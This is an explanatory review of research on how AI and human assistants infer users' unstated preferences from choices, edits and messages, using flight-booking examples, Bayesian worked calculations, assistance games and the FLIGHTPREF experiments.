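# Learning unstated user preferences from repeated interaction with assistants

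## What an assistant has to learn, and what it can observe

A personal assistant, whether a person or an AI system, does things for someone else, such as booking flights, ordering groceries and drafting replies. To do this well, it has to know what that person likes, and people put only part of that into words. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Boston next Friday, and the assistant books one for $180 with a nine-hour layover. The traveller would happily have paid $80 more for another flight listed on the same page, which had a one-hour stop. The assistant followed the request, but it did not know how much this traveller minds waiting in airports.

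*PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play the users of chat assistants, includes a very similar case. The simulated traveller wanted the cheapest flight from New York to Los Angeles "as long as my preferences are satisfied", but did not say what the preferences were. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 immediately recorded a $280 Southwest flight via Houston. This was the wrong flight, because the traveller wanted American Airlines, one layover with legs of similar length, and lounge access. *PersonaChatBench* acknowledges that taking the cheapest plausible flight was a defensible reading of the request.

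### Preferences, stated and unstated

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to a particular person. One traveller prefers a flight with a short stop to one with a long layover, while a student with friends in the layover city might prefer the long layover.

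An assistant that will face thousands of flights cannot store a separate comparison for every pair. Researchers therefore usually summarise the comparisons in a reward function, a rule that scores each option by how much the user (the person whom the assistant serves) values it. The user prefers whichever option scores higher. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, write the reward function of someone booking flights as a weighted sum:

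$$r_\theta(x) = \theta_1\phi_1(x) + \theta_2\phi_2(x) + \dots$$

Each $\phi_i(x)$ is a feature of flight $x$, such as its price or number of stops, and each $\theta_i$ is the weight the user puts on that feature. A negative weight on price means the user prefers cheaper flights, other things equal. Learning the user's preferences then means learning the weights. This is a simplification because the sum can't represent a traveller who minds layovers only when they are overnight, unless overnight layovers are included as a feature.

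A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, while a revealed preference is what their choices imply they prefer. The two can disagree. For example, a traveller may say that price matters most but repeatedly pay extra to avoid a connection. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) is named for this kind of disagreement.

An unstated preference guides a user's choices, but the user has not put it into words for the assistant. Sometimes the user forgot to mention it. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle preferences that shift during a conversation, opens with a flight example in which the user has not mentioned the dates, and the assistant could settle the matter with one question. Other preferences are hard to phrase. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a traveller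 who had a sense of the hotel she wanted but could not turn it into keywords or filters. She preferred to browse until she recognised what suited her. An assistant would probably learn more by watching her browse than by questioning her. Human travel agents already use indirect evidence. One whom Sun and colleagues interviewed asks new clients about memorable moments on past trips, and took a story about a meal in Paris as a sign that food mattered to the client.

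Users may also not have formed a preference yet. The user in *AcCoRD* realises that they need checked luggage only when the agent shows them a fare that includes it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that an agent cannot retrieve such preferences by asking and has to help the user construct them. Past choices are not much help either, since the user made them before the preference existed.

### Why one choice is not enough

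In the example of the two flights to Boston, suppose that only price and layover matter, and let $w$ be the number of dollars the user would pay to avoid one hour of layover. If the user picks the $260 flight over the $180 one, they pay $80 to save eight hours, so $w$ is at least 10, but it could be 11 or 200.

On the next trip, the user turns down a $350 nonstop and takes a $200 flight with a five-hour layover. They would not pay $150 to save five hours, so $w$ is at most 30. On a third trip, they pay $80 more to avoid a four-hour layover, so $w$ is at least 20. The assistant can now make some choices without asking. If a nonstop costs $50 more than a flight with a five-hour layover, the nonstop is the better choice for any $w$ between 20 and 30. If it costs $50 more than a flight with a two-hour layover, each hour saved costs $25, which is within the range, so the assistant should still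 ask.

Real users sometimes hurry or misread a departure time, so assistants usually keep a probability for each candidate value (the prior before a choice, the posterior after it) and update those probabilities after each choice instead of ruling values out. Real flights also have more than two features. If the $260 flight was on JetBlue, the user may have been paying for the airline.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same observed behaviour. Collecting more of the same behaviour may not solve it, because several reward functions can remain consistent with a source of data even when the data are unlimited (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). If a commuter has the same two shuttles to choose from every Monday and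 always picks the same one, an assistant soon learns nothing more from the choice. Varied data help more, because behaviour across several tasks, or evidence of several kinds, can remove ambiguity that any one source leaves (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) formalizes the repeated case. A person faces a series of tasks, each with its own goal, and brings the same lasting preferences to all of them. The assistant proposes what to do. If the proposal falls well short by the person's standards, that counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates what they would have done. The assistant tries to keep the number of surprises low.

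An assistant that could choose its tasks could narrow down each weight by binary search, much as the three trips above happened to do. A booking assistant can't choose which trips the user takes. Amin and colleagues argue that this matters less than one might fear. The assistant learns little from a familiar task, but it presumably already knows how to handle it. An unfamiliar task may well lead it to make a mistake, which it can learn from.

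The assistant also does not need the exact reward function. Adding 10 to every flight's score does not change any choice, and Amin and colleagues treat reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent. To book flights, the assistant only needs weights that lead it to pick the flights the user would pick.

### What the assistant can observe

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating nearly everything a user does as a choice from an option set, the alternatives available at that moment. They assume that the user chose roughly the best option according to the user's own reward function. To infer that function, the assistant has to work out what else the user could have done and what each alternative would have led to. When a user clicks on one of three flights, the option set is on the screen, but often the assistant has to guess what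 it was. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong too.

Choices between visible options are the clearest evidence of a user's preferences, but they can still be ambiguous. The JetBlue flight that a user picks may also be the most expensive one, so the choice alone doesn't show which feature mattered. Choices can also depend on circumstances. One traveller told Sun and colleagues that she had moved her dates to catch the whale-watching season. An assistant that saw only her bookings might infer that she likes flying in that month.

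A request can reveal more about a user than which option they want. Lin and colleagues observe that a user who says "the JetBlue flight", when "the expensive flight" would have identified the same one, hints at what matters to them. But the airline's name may simply have been the quickest way to refer to the flight. Words also mean different things to different people. Another of the travellers in the interviews ticked "nature" as an interest on a travel site and was shown beaches, which they did not count as nature.

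When users edit an assistant's work, they change it directly, for example by replacing a 6 a.m. departure with one at 9 a.m. Jeon and colleagues interpret an improved version as a comparison in which the user prefers the new version to the old one. It is less clear how broadly that preference applies, since the user may dislike early starts or may have had a breakfast meeting that day. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give an example from the building game Minecraft. An assistant builds the walls of a house too tall, the human breaks one block, and the assistant lowers the rest to match. The assistant was right in that case, but a user who breaks a single block might instead want a window.

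Corrections in words vary in how much they reveal about a user's preferences. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts negative reactions in chat into rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying that it is wrong and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information. If a user rejects a suggested flight with "Not that one", the assistant can rule out only that flight, but if the user adds "I have to land before noon", it can also rule out every flight that lands at noon or later. It can also be hard to tell whether a message is a correction, since a follow-up may advance the task instead of revising it, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes. For example, "What about Saturday?" could be a rejection of Friday's flight or the start of a search for a return flight.

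Silence is the most common reaction and the hardest to interpret. It could count as mild approval if the user was paying attention. In the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, a user who could have switched a robot off but did nothing has chosen to let it continue. But users may ignore a suggestion for other reasons, and *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) lists being physically occupied or in company among them. The scoring instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) treat silence, or moving on without comment, as no clear verdict. This caution seems right for a suggestion in a notification that the user may never have opened, but it is harder to defend for a flight booking that the user read, paid for and used.

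Rating buttons do not supply the missing evidence about preferences. *UXBench* (2026) points out that users have little reason to press "like" or "dislike", because doing so does almost nothing to get their task done. Other actions are ambiguous, because someone who shares an answer, for example, may be pleased with it or about to complain about it.

### The assistance game and its origins

A user who knows that an assistant is learning from them can act so as to be understood, and the assistance game models that situation. The user and the assistant share one reward function, but only the user knows it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal version in which chance first draws the reward weights $\theta$ from a distribution known to both players, and only the user sees the result. At each step both players act, observe each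 other's action and receive the same reward. Because the reward is shared, the assistant gains from finding out $\theta$ and the user gains from teaching it, although the rules require neither. A user in such a game might say "JetBlue, because I can't stand Delta" when "JetBlue" would have been enough for today's booking. The model assumes that the user knows their own reward function and that it stays fixed, but some travellers discover what they want halfway through a search.

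The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the approach was highly influential, but most economists have not adopted his definition and still think of a preference as a mental evaluation that lies behind the choice. An assistant needs to make the same distinction, because a user can choose something they don't prefer, such as by booking the wrong flight by mistake.

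Computer scientists came to the problem through reinforcement learning, in which a program starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell introduced in 1998 and developed with Ng in 2000, starts from observed behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this method for assistants. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that adopts the reward function of someone it sees making coffee will try to get coffee for itself instead of for that person. The more serious flaw is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. Hadfield-Menell suggested on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that most people would behave differently if they knew their new robot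 was watching.

Fern and colleagues described a closely related model in 2014, two years before the 2016 model, but treated the user as part of the environment rather than as a player. The wider family of models has since become known as "assistance games". *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as the base case of this family.

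### Four choices in every experiment

Researchers measuring how well an assistant learns must first choose an algorithm, a language model or another person to play the assistant. A human assistant provides a baseline for judging the machines, but also already knows from experience what travellers tend to dislike.

The experimenters must also decide whose preferences the assistant is to learn. Participants can act on their own preferences or on invented ones that the experimenters assign. A program, called a simulated user, can also take the participants' place. Each step away from people's own preferences reduces ecological validity, the resemblance between the experiment and the everyday situation that its conclusions are about. But experimenters who wrote the preferences can check every guess against them, whereas a real user's satisfaction, as *UPSHIFT* puts it, exists only in that user's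 judgement.

A flat fee rewards participants only for taking part. In the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, both players instead gain points when the assistant guesses correctly and lose them when it guesses wrongly. This recreates the shared reward of an assistance game and gives the user a reason to explain what they want. The game does not establish whether people make the same effort when booking a real flight.

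Finally, experimenters need a way to score success. A common measure is held-out accuracy, which is how often the learned preferences pick the user's best option from option sets the assistant did not learn from. Another is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, which requires knowing the true ones. An assistant can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. For example, it may badly misjudge how a user feels about an airline that rarely flies their routes and still book the right flight nearly every time.

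## Working backwards from choices to preferences

After a user picks a flight, the assistant updates its probabilities by working out how likely someone with each possible set of preferences was to make that choice. The update requires Bayes' rule, a reward function, and a rule that links rewards to choices.

### From rewards to choices and back

Suppose the assistant scores flights on only two features, cheapness and directness, each from 0 to 1. The weighted sum then has two terms:

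$$r_\theta(x) = \theta_1\,\text{cheapness}(x) + \theta_2\,\text{directness}(x)$$

The softmax choice rule, which economists call the logit model, turns these scores into probabilities. If the option set is $S$, a user with weights $\theta$ picks flight $x$ with probability

$$P(x \mid \theta, S) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x' \in S} e^{\beta r_\theta(x')}}$$

The reliability parameter $\beta$ controls how closely choices follow the scores. At $\beta = 0$ the user picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the user comes closer to always picking the best flight. At $\beta = 4$, a user who values one of two flights 0.5 higher than the other picks it 88% of the time. Only the product of $\beta$ and the weights matters, so doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities the same.

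Bayes' rule then runs the calculation backwards, from the choice to the weights:

$$P(\theta \mid x, S) = \frac{P(x \mid \theta, S)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(x \mid \theta', S)\,P(\theta')}$$

$P(\theta)$ is the prior and the left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator is the probability of the choice averaged over everything the user might want. If almost anyone would have made the choice, the posterior stays close to the prior.

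### Two bookings and three possible users

In a simple example, the assistant initially assigns equal probability to three possible users, all with $\beta = 4$. Their weights on cheapness and directness are (1, 0) for the price-minded user, (0, 1) for the time-minded user and (0.5, 0.5) for the balanced user. The first search returns a very cheap flight with long connections, which scores (1, 0) on cheapness and directness, an expensive nonstop at (0, 1), and a compromise at (0.6, 0.6). The user chooses the compromise.

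The price-minded user values these flights at 1, 0 and 0.6, so the probability of taking the compromise is $e^{2.4}/(e^{4} + e^{0} + e^{2.4})$, or about 0.17. By symmetry, the probability is the same for the time-minded user. The balanced user values the flights at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 and takes the compromise with probability 0.43. Because the priors are equal, the assistant divides each of these probabilities by the sum of all three, which gives posterior probabilities of 0.22, 0.22 and 0.56.

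The second search returns flights at (0.9, 0.2), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9), and the user picks the first, which is the cheap one. A time-minded user would make that choice in only 4% of cases.

| Possible user | Chance of first choice | Posterior after it | Chance of second choice | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-minded (1, 0) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Time-minded (0, 1) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
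| Balanced (0.5, 0.5) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

After these two choices, the time-minded user is very unlikely and the other two are almost equally likely. The balanced user also liked the cheap flight best on the second trip, but only slightly (0.55 against 0.5 for each of the other flights), so would often have picked a different one.

To break the tie, the assistant needs to offer a choice that the two remaining users would make differently. A choice between flights at (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) is useless, because all three users take the better flight with probability 0.96. A choice between (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) is much more informative, because the price-minded user takes the cheap flight 88% of the time and the balanced user takes it 27% of the time. The posterior probability of the price-minded user rises to 0.75 if the actual user takes the cheap flight, and that of the balanced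 user rises to 0.83 if they take the nonstop.

Suppose the assistant has to book one of these two flights without asking. The user probably prefers the nonstop (probability 0.54), but the cheap flight has the higher expected reward, 0.72 against 0.64, because a price-minded user would lose more from the wrong booking than a balanced user would. The comparison assumes that a point of reward is worth the same to both kinds of user.

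The conclusion also depends heavily on $\beta$, which sets how often users are assumed to slip. At $\beta = 10$, the same two bookings give a 0.94 probability that the user is balanced and 0.06 that the user is price-minded, because a very reliable price-minded user would almost never have passed up the cheapest flight on the first trip.

### How people infer each other's preferences

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people reason about each other in this way. Its model adds up the value of an option's parts, uses the softmax rule to predict choices, and uses Bayes' rule to work back from choices to preferences.

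In one experiment, 85 students each received 47 cards showing choices people had made between bags of candy or between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X or could tolerate shock X. Taking a single piece of X over a bag of four other candies was very strong evidence that the person liked X. Taking a bag with X and three other candies over a single candy was little evidence, since nearly anyone would want the fuller bag.

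The rank correlation between the model's ordering and the students' average ordering was 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jern and colleagues did not fit the model to the students' answers. They also tried using only the probability of the choice if X were the person's favourite, without dividing by how likely the choice was overall. This version counts taking the only bag on offer as strong evidence of liking what is in it, and its correlation for candy was −0.51.

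Jern and colleagues also compared the Bayesian model with a rival built from ten simple features of a choice, such as the number of options the person gave up. For candy, the rival could not match the Bayesian model even with all ten features, but for shocks it needed only two to do better. A single feature beat the Bayesian model for 21 of the 39 students they analysed in the shock group, though the best feature varied between students. People may therefore use cruder shortcuts when they reason about things others want to avoid, which for a travel assistant would include layovers and baggage fees.

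The second experiment, with 160 online participants, included a case that the psychologist Newtson had tested in 1974 but could not explain. Lee takes a bag with candies X and A over two other bags of two candies each. Rachel takes X alone over two single candies. Lee gave up more candies, which suggests that he likes X more, but he may have wanted A. Participants judged that Rachel liked X more, and the model's inference matches. If Rachel values X as highly as anyone could, she would not prefer any other single candy. Lee could value X just as highly and still value one of the other bags more in total.

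In the third experiment, 30 participants compared people who had made the same choice different numbers of times. Participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence of a preference. Repetition would add no information if people always took the option they liked best, so participants apparently expect others to choose somewhat unreliably, which is how the softmax rule models choice.

These experiments used imaginary choosers and gave participants no reason to think one candy was more popular than another. Someone acting as a travel assistant, by contrast, starts with opinions about what travellers like. Jern and colleagues leave open where such priors come from, but they mention the hypothesis that people start from their own tastes.

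They also point out two weaknesses of the model. Suppose a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. If the commuter still drives, the model infers a stronger liking for driving than before, although nothing relevant has changed. A flight assistant could make this mistake when two partner airlines list the same flight under different numbers. A related rule, the probit model, can avoid the problem by treating similar options as linked, and it predicted the students' orderings about as well. The other weakness is that the model simply adds up the values of separate items, but chips and salsa can be better together than their separate values suggest.

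### Preferences and mistakes

In the flight example, changing $\beta$ from 4 to 10 changed the conclusion even though the user's behaviour stayed the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a "planner", which is whatever leads from the person's wants to their actions, including every bias and mistake. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is that there is always a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward.

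A traveller who always books the 6 a.m. flight may like early flights and choose well, may have no preferences and book it out of habit, or may hate early flights and always pick what they hate most. All three explanations fit every booking, so more bookings can't decide between them. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the assistant already knows what the person would do in every situation.

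The reversed account also fits the softmax formula, because flipping the sign of both $\beta$ and the weights leaves every probability unchanged. Only the designers' assumption that $\beta$ is positive keeps an assistant from concluding that its user prefers the options they reject.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account that fits a person's behaviour would not reliably identify their preferences. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner. The absurd accounts are among the simplest, because they are little more than a copy of the behaviour. The reversed account is about as simple as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs. The true account has to describe the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will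 pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that it is longer than the absurd ones.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an assistant needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

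The softmax rule with a positive $\beta$ is an assumption of this sort. It rules out a traveller who seeks out what they hate, so the designer of a booking assistant need not worry about the theorem's strangest cases. Systematic errors are a more practical problem. If a user always takes the flight at the top of the page, a softmax assistant will infer that they prefer whatever the top flights have in common, such as an airline that pays for the position. Further bookings will make it more confident in this inference. The assistant could ask the user which bookings were mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

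### Users who are still learning what they like

The softmax rule also assumes that users know how much they value each option, but someone who has never flown with an airline may not. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this situation by adapting the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with unknown average payoffs, and has to divide their turns between trying new arms and returning to good ones. The player's regret is the total reward they lose compared with always pulling the best arm.

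In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The user asks for an arm, such as one of four unfamiliar airlines.
2. The assistant pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The user experiences the result, but the assistant never sees it and has to learn from the user's later requests.

If the user already knows their preferences and asks for the best airline most often, the assistant can book whichever airline the user has requested most. Its expected regret, meaning the total loss from not always booking the best airline, then stays below a fixed limit however many trips the user takes. With a user who is still learning, the same policy can fail. Suppose the user's first flight on the better airline goes badly. They switch to an airline that is reliably acceptable, the assistant settles on it too, and neither of them tries the better one again. Chan and colleagues prove that this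 happens with positive probability when the user always requests whatever has been best so far, so the expected regret keeps growing. An assistant can prevent this by sometimes booking an airline the user did not ask for, less and less often over time, though real travellers might not put up with that.

The model also shows that a user who chooses poorly can be easy to help. A "win-stay, lose-shift" user asks for the same airline after a good flight and a random other one after a bad flight. Without help this is a weak strategy, since the user leaves even the best airline after one bad trip. But the assistant can tell from each request whether the last flight was good or bad, so it has the full record of results and can apply the best known strategy to it.

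Chan and colleagues checked this in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. With a trained assistant, the win-stay, lose-shift player had an average regret of 3.5. The best unassisted player, which used an optimal strategy called the Gittins index, averaged 3.2. Giving the Gittins player an assistant lowered its reward by about 0.7 points and put it behind the assisted win-stay, lose-shift player. Chan and colleagues attribute that loss to imperfect training, and an ideal assistant could always avoid it by doing what the user asked. Players who chose more randomly were harder to help. Across strategies, assisted players had lower regret when their first five requests revealed more about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

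An assistant that wrongly assumed its user already knew the best arm produced worse results than no assistance for four of the five learning strategies. A rough model of learning worked better. Chan and colleagues trained one assistant for a user who usually requests the best arm so far and sometimes a random one. It helped all four learners whose strategies were not optimal, although three of them learned in other ways.

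Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a user who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than one who has finished. In their simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons to get an apple or a banana. If the buttons give fruit at random, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their presses don't reveal which fruit they prefer. Someone who doesn't know it may press the same button again after getting an apple and switch after a banana, which reveals that they like apples. But the assistant has to know that the person is learning. In a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, when Giles and Chan treated a learner as someone who had finished learning, 181 demonstrations raised the probability of the true reward function only slightly from its initial 4%.

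Lawrence Chan, the first author of the bandit paper, later reviewed it in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He considers its main result to be the proof that ignoring the user's learning can do lasting damage. He now finds the result about poor players, which the paper had called surprising, "pretty obvious", because informing your partner can be worthwhile in a cooperative game. He worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and thinks a small application with real human data would have made the paper much stronger. That criticism seems right, since every user in both papers is a short program and neither paper establishes which learning strategy a traveller follows.

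### Preferences that change

A traveller with settled preferences may still want speed on a business trip and a low fare on a holiday. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game of $T$ rounds in which the preference $\theta^{(t)}$ can change every round. The user sees the current preference and acts, for example by making a short request. The assistant sees only this action and responds. Both then observe the shared reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

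Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's results with those of the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight. The user's rule $\pi_H$ assigns a request to every preference, and the assistant's rule $\pi_A$ assigns a response to every request. The "assistance regret" is

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

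The second sum is the reward that the pair earned with the rules they used in each round. The factor $\alpha$ lowers the target to a fraction of the best possible total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set it to $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63, and give algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed rules would have earned. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing new rules, the regret bound improves to $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the bound on the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

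Finding the best rules is difficult because there are so many possibilities. With ten preferences, five requests and five responses, there are about 30 billion pairs of rules. A user with only three possible requests can get at most three different responses, so the players must find the three that together satisfy the most preferences. This is a version of a known hard problem. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible result in every such game.

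The guarantee is of little use to a traveller. Since rewards never exceed 1, the regret can't exceed $0.63T$ anyway. With five requests and five responses, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the $T^{3/4}$ bound becomes tighter than that only after more than two million rounds, and the $\sqrt{T}$ bound after about six thousand. The user must also follow a particular learning algorithm, and the assistant must see the reward after every round, but a booking assistant rarely learns how satisfied its user was.

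The preferences may change, but not in response to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an adversary who picks each preference after seeing the earlier rounds can keep the players permanently behind the best fixed rules. With three preferences and two requests, the players can score at least a sixth of a point per round less than those rules. Users' tastes can also respond to what an assistant books, even though users are not adversaries. A traveller may get used to extra legroom, for example, and choosing can itself create a preference.

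### Training people to choose as the model assumes

Most attempts to address these failures change the assistant's model to suit the user. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead try to change how people choose, so that their choices fit the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements.) Participants learned the scoring of a delivery game on a grid and then compared pairs of short routes. Under one model, people prefer the route that collects more points. Under another, they prefer the route with better decisions, measured by how little it departs from the best possible play. The two models can favour different routes, because a detour for a coin can earn more points over a short route and still be a poor decision.

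Showing participants each route's score under one of the models moved their choices towards that model. A real assistant would not have these scores, so this experiment, with about 40 people per group, was a test of principle. Training was more practical. After lessons and practice in applying one of the models, groups of ten people followed it significantly more closely than an untrained group. Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards the points model, but asking about "better decision-making" did not significantly shift them towards the decisions model.

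Closer agreement between people's choices and the model did not always produce a better estimate of the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got comparatively poor estimates from the choices of people trained on the points model. They attribute this to different reward functions predicting the same choices under that model. In a new game, people trained on the points model still followed it, but people trained on the decisions model followed it no more closely than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the decisions model had tired them. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to move people towards a third model moved them significantly only towards the decisions model.

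A more basic objection to using this approach for unstated preferences is that the experimenters taught every participant the reward function before asking for any choices. The results therefore show that people can apply a known scoring system in a prescribed way. A traveller choosing a flight has no such system and may not know how much an hour of waiting is worth to them. Training could help the traveller choose more consistently, but it could also teach them to ignore whatever the model leaves out, such as a dislike of overnight layovers.

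## Experiments in which people play user and assistant

Unlike the experiments described so far, Lin and colleagues' game FLIGHTPREF pairs a person who has preferences with another person who must learn them. One plays a customer and the other plays the customer's new personal assistant. Researchers still use the game's flight-booking task. For example, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tests language models on a later version in which the user picks flights but does not describe them.

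### The flight-booking game

Lin and colleagues recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers first had to play for 15 minutes to show they would participate actively. Random pairs then played six games of six rounds each. The instructions described a customer who books flights for business meetings and hopes the assistant will eventually manage without help, like an assistant who knows that "Bob hates redeyes" and books him an afternoon flight.

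At the start of each game, the user received new preferences in the form of random weights on eight flight features, so some users had to act as if they liked expensive flights. The assistant could not see the weights. In the first round, both players saw the same three flights and the user described the best one in their own words. In each later round, three new flights appeared and the assistant either booked one or asked for help. After a request for help or a wrong booking, the user described the right flight. Both players lost points when the assistant asked for help, and lost more when it booked the wrong flight.

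The data consist of 813 games and 2,568 messages, about three per game. If every game ran its full six rounds, the assistants booked the right flight in nearly half of the rounds without any message about the available flights.

The messages varied in how much they revealed about users' preferences. "I like the flight that is $64" identifies one flight but is almost useless in the next round. Other users tried to list all their tastes at once, starting with "i need a flight with any airline but jet blue" and then covering prices and stops. Even these lists omitted trade-offs, such as whether a user who likes Delta and dislikes stops would prefer a Delta flight with two stops to an American flight with one. Many messages fell in between, such as "one stop that is short", which identifies a flight and also suggests something about the user's taste.

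### From a message to a preference

The model that Lin and colleagues built assumes that users speak for two purposes. They want the assistant to book the right flight now, and they want it to understand their tastes so that it can book well later. If $u$ is the message, $S$ the option set and $\theta$ the user's weights, the probability of the message is

$$P(u \mid \theta, S) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, S) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

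The parameter $\alpha$, which Lin and colleagues call "nearsightedness", is the weight on getting today's flight right.

To calculate the first term, the model computes which flight a user with weights $\theta$ would want, assuming that users always want their best option. It then estimates how likely the user would be to use this message, rather than another, to pick out that flight. The second term is the probability that a user with these weights would say this when describing their tastes in general, regardless of the flights on offer. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the weights, as it did for choices, and the posterior after one message becomes the prior for the next.

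A made-up example shows how the two terms differ. Suppose the JetBlue flight is the most expensive of three, and the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to care only about flying JetBlue, only about flying expensively or only about flying cheaply. The possible messages are "the JetBlue flight", "the expensive flight" and "the cheap flight". A user describing their tastes chooses the message that matches those tastes 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The user says "the JetBlue flight".

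| Possible user | Posterior from implied choice only ($\alpha = 1$) | Posterior from wording only ($\alpha = 0$) | Posterior from both ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Likes expensive flights | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Likes cheap flights | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The implied choice doesn't distinguish the first two users, because both want the same flight and either "JetBlue" or "expensive" would identify it. The wording favours JetBlue. When the assistant combines both kinds of evidence, a preference for JetBlue is more likely, but a preference for expensive flights remains possible. The user who likes cheap flights also keeps a small probability, even though they would not want this flight, because the formula adds its two terms instead of multiplying them. This probably reduces the effect of errors about which flight a message refers to.

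In the real model, neural networks trained on the players' messages supply these probabilities. One estimates which of the three flights a message refers to, and it identified the best flight 74% of the time. Another scores how well a message fits a set of weights.

### Why wording helps early and choices help later

Lin and colleagues had the model read each game's messages in order and update its estimate of the weights after each one. They then measured held-out accuracy on 1,000 random sets of three flights, where random guessing would score about 33%. The full model, with $\alpha = 0.5$, reached 59.1%, compared with 57.8% using only the wording and 52.8% using only the implied choice. An assistant that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the other five would score 60.2%, so the full model had learned roughly as much as that assistant would know.

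Wording was most useful when there were few messages, because users tended to mention their strongest preferences first. A user who hates American Airlines says so, which immediately reveals one of the most important weights. The implied choice reveals less, since many users with different preferences would want the same flight. As the game went on, though, users often repeated the same few preferences, while each new flight they wanted gave some information about all eight features. For example, a user might never mention arrival times but keep asking for flights that land late. The full model's lead over wording alone generally grew with the number of messages and was statistically significant at five or more.

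Considering what else the user might have said helped more than combining the two sources did. Two versions that skipped this step and mapped words directly to weights scored 53.6% and 52.7%.

Some messages suited one model much better than the other. The wording-only model did best on messages such as "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american". Short messages such as "the cheaper the better", which left seven other features of the flight unmentioned, suited the choice-only model best. The model would have reached 62.9% if it had used the more reliable source in every round, but Lin and colleagues point out that a message like "i like the cheap jetblue flight" leaves unclear which source that is.

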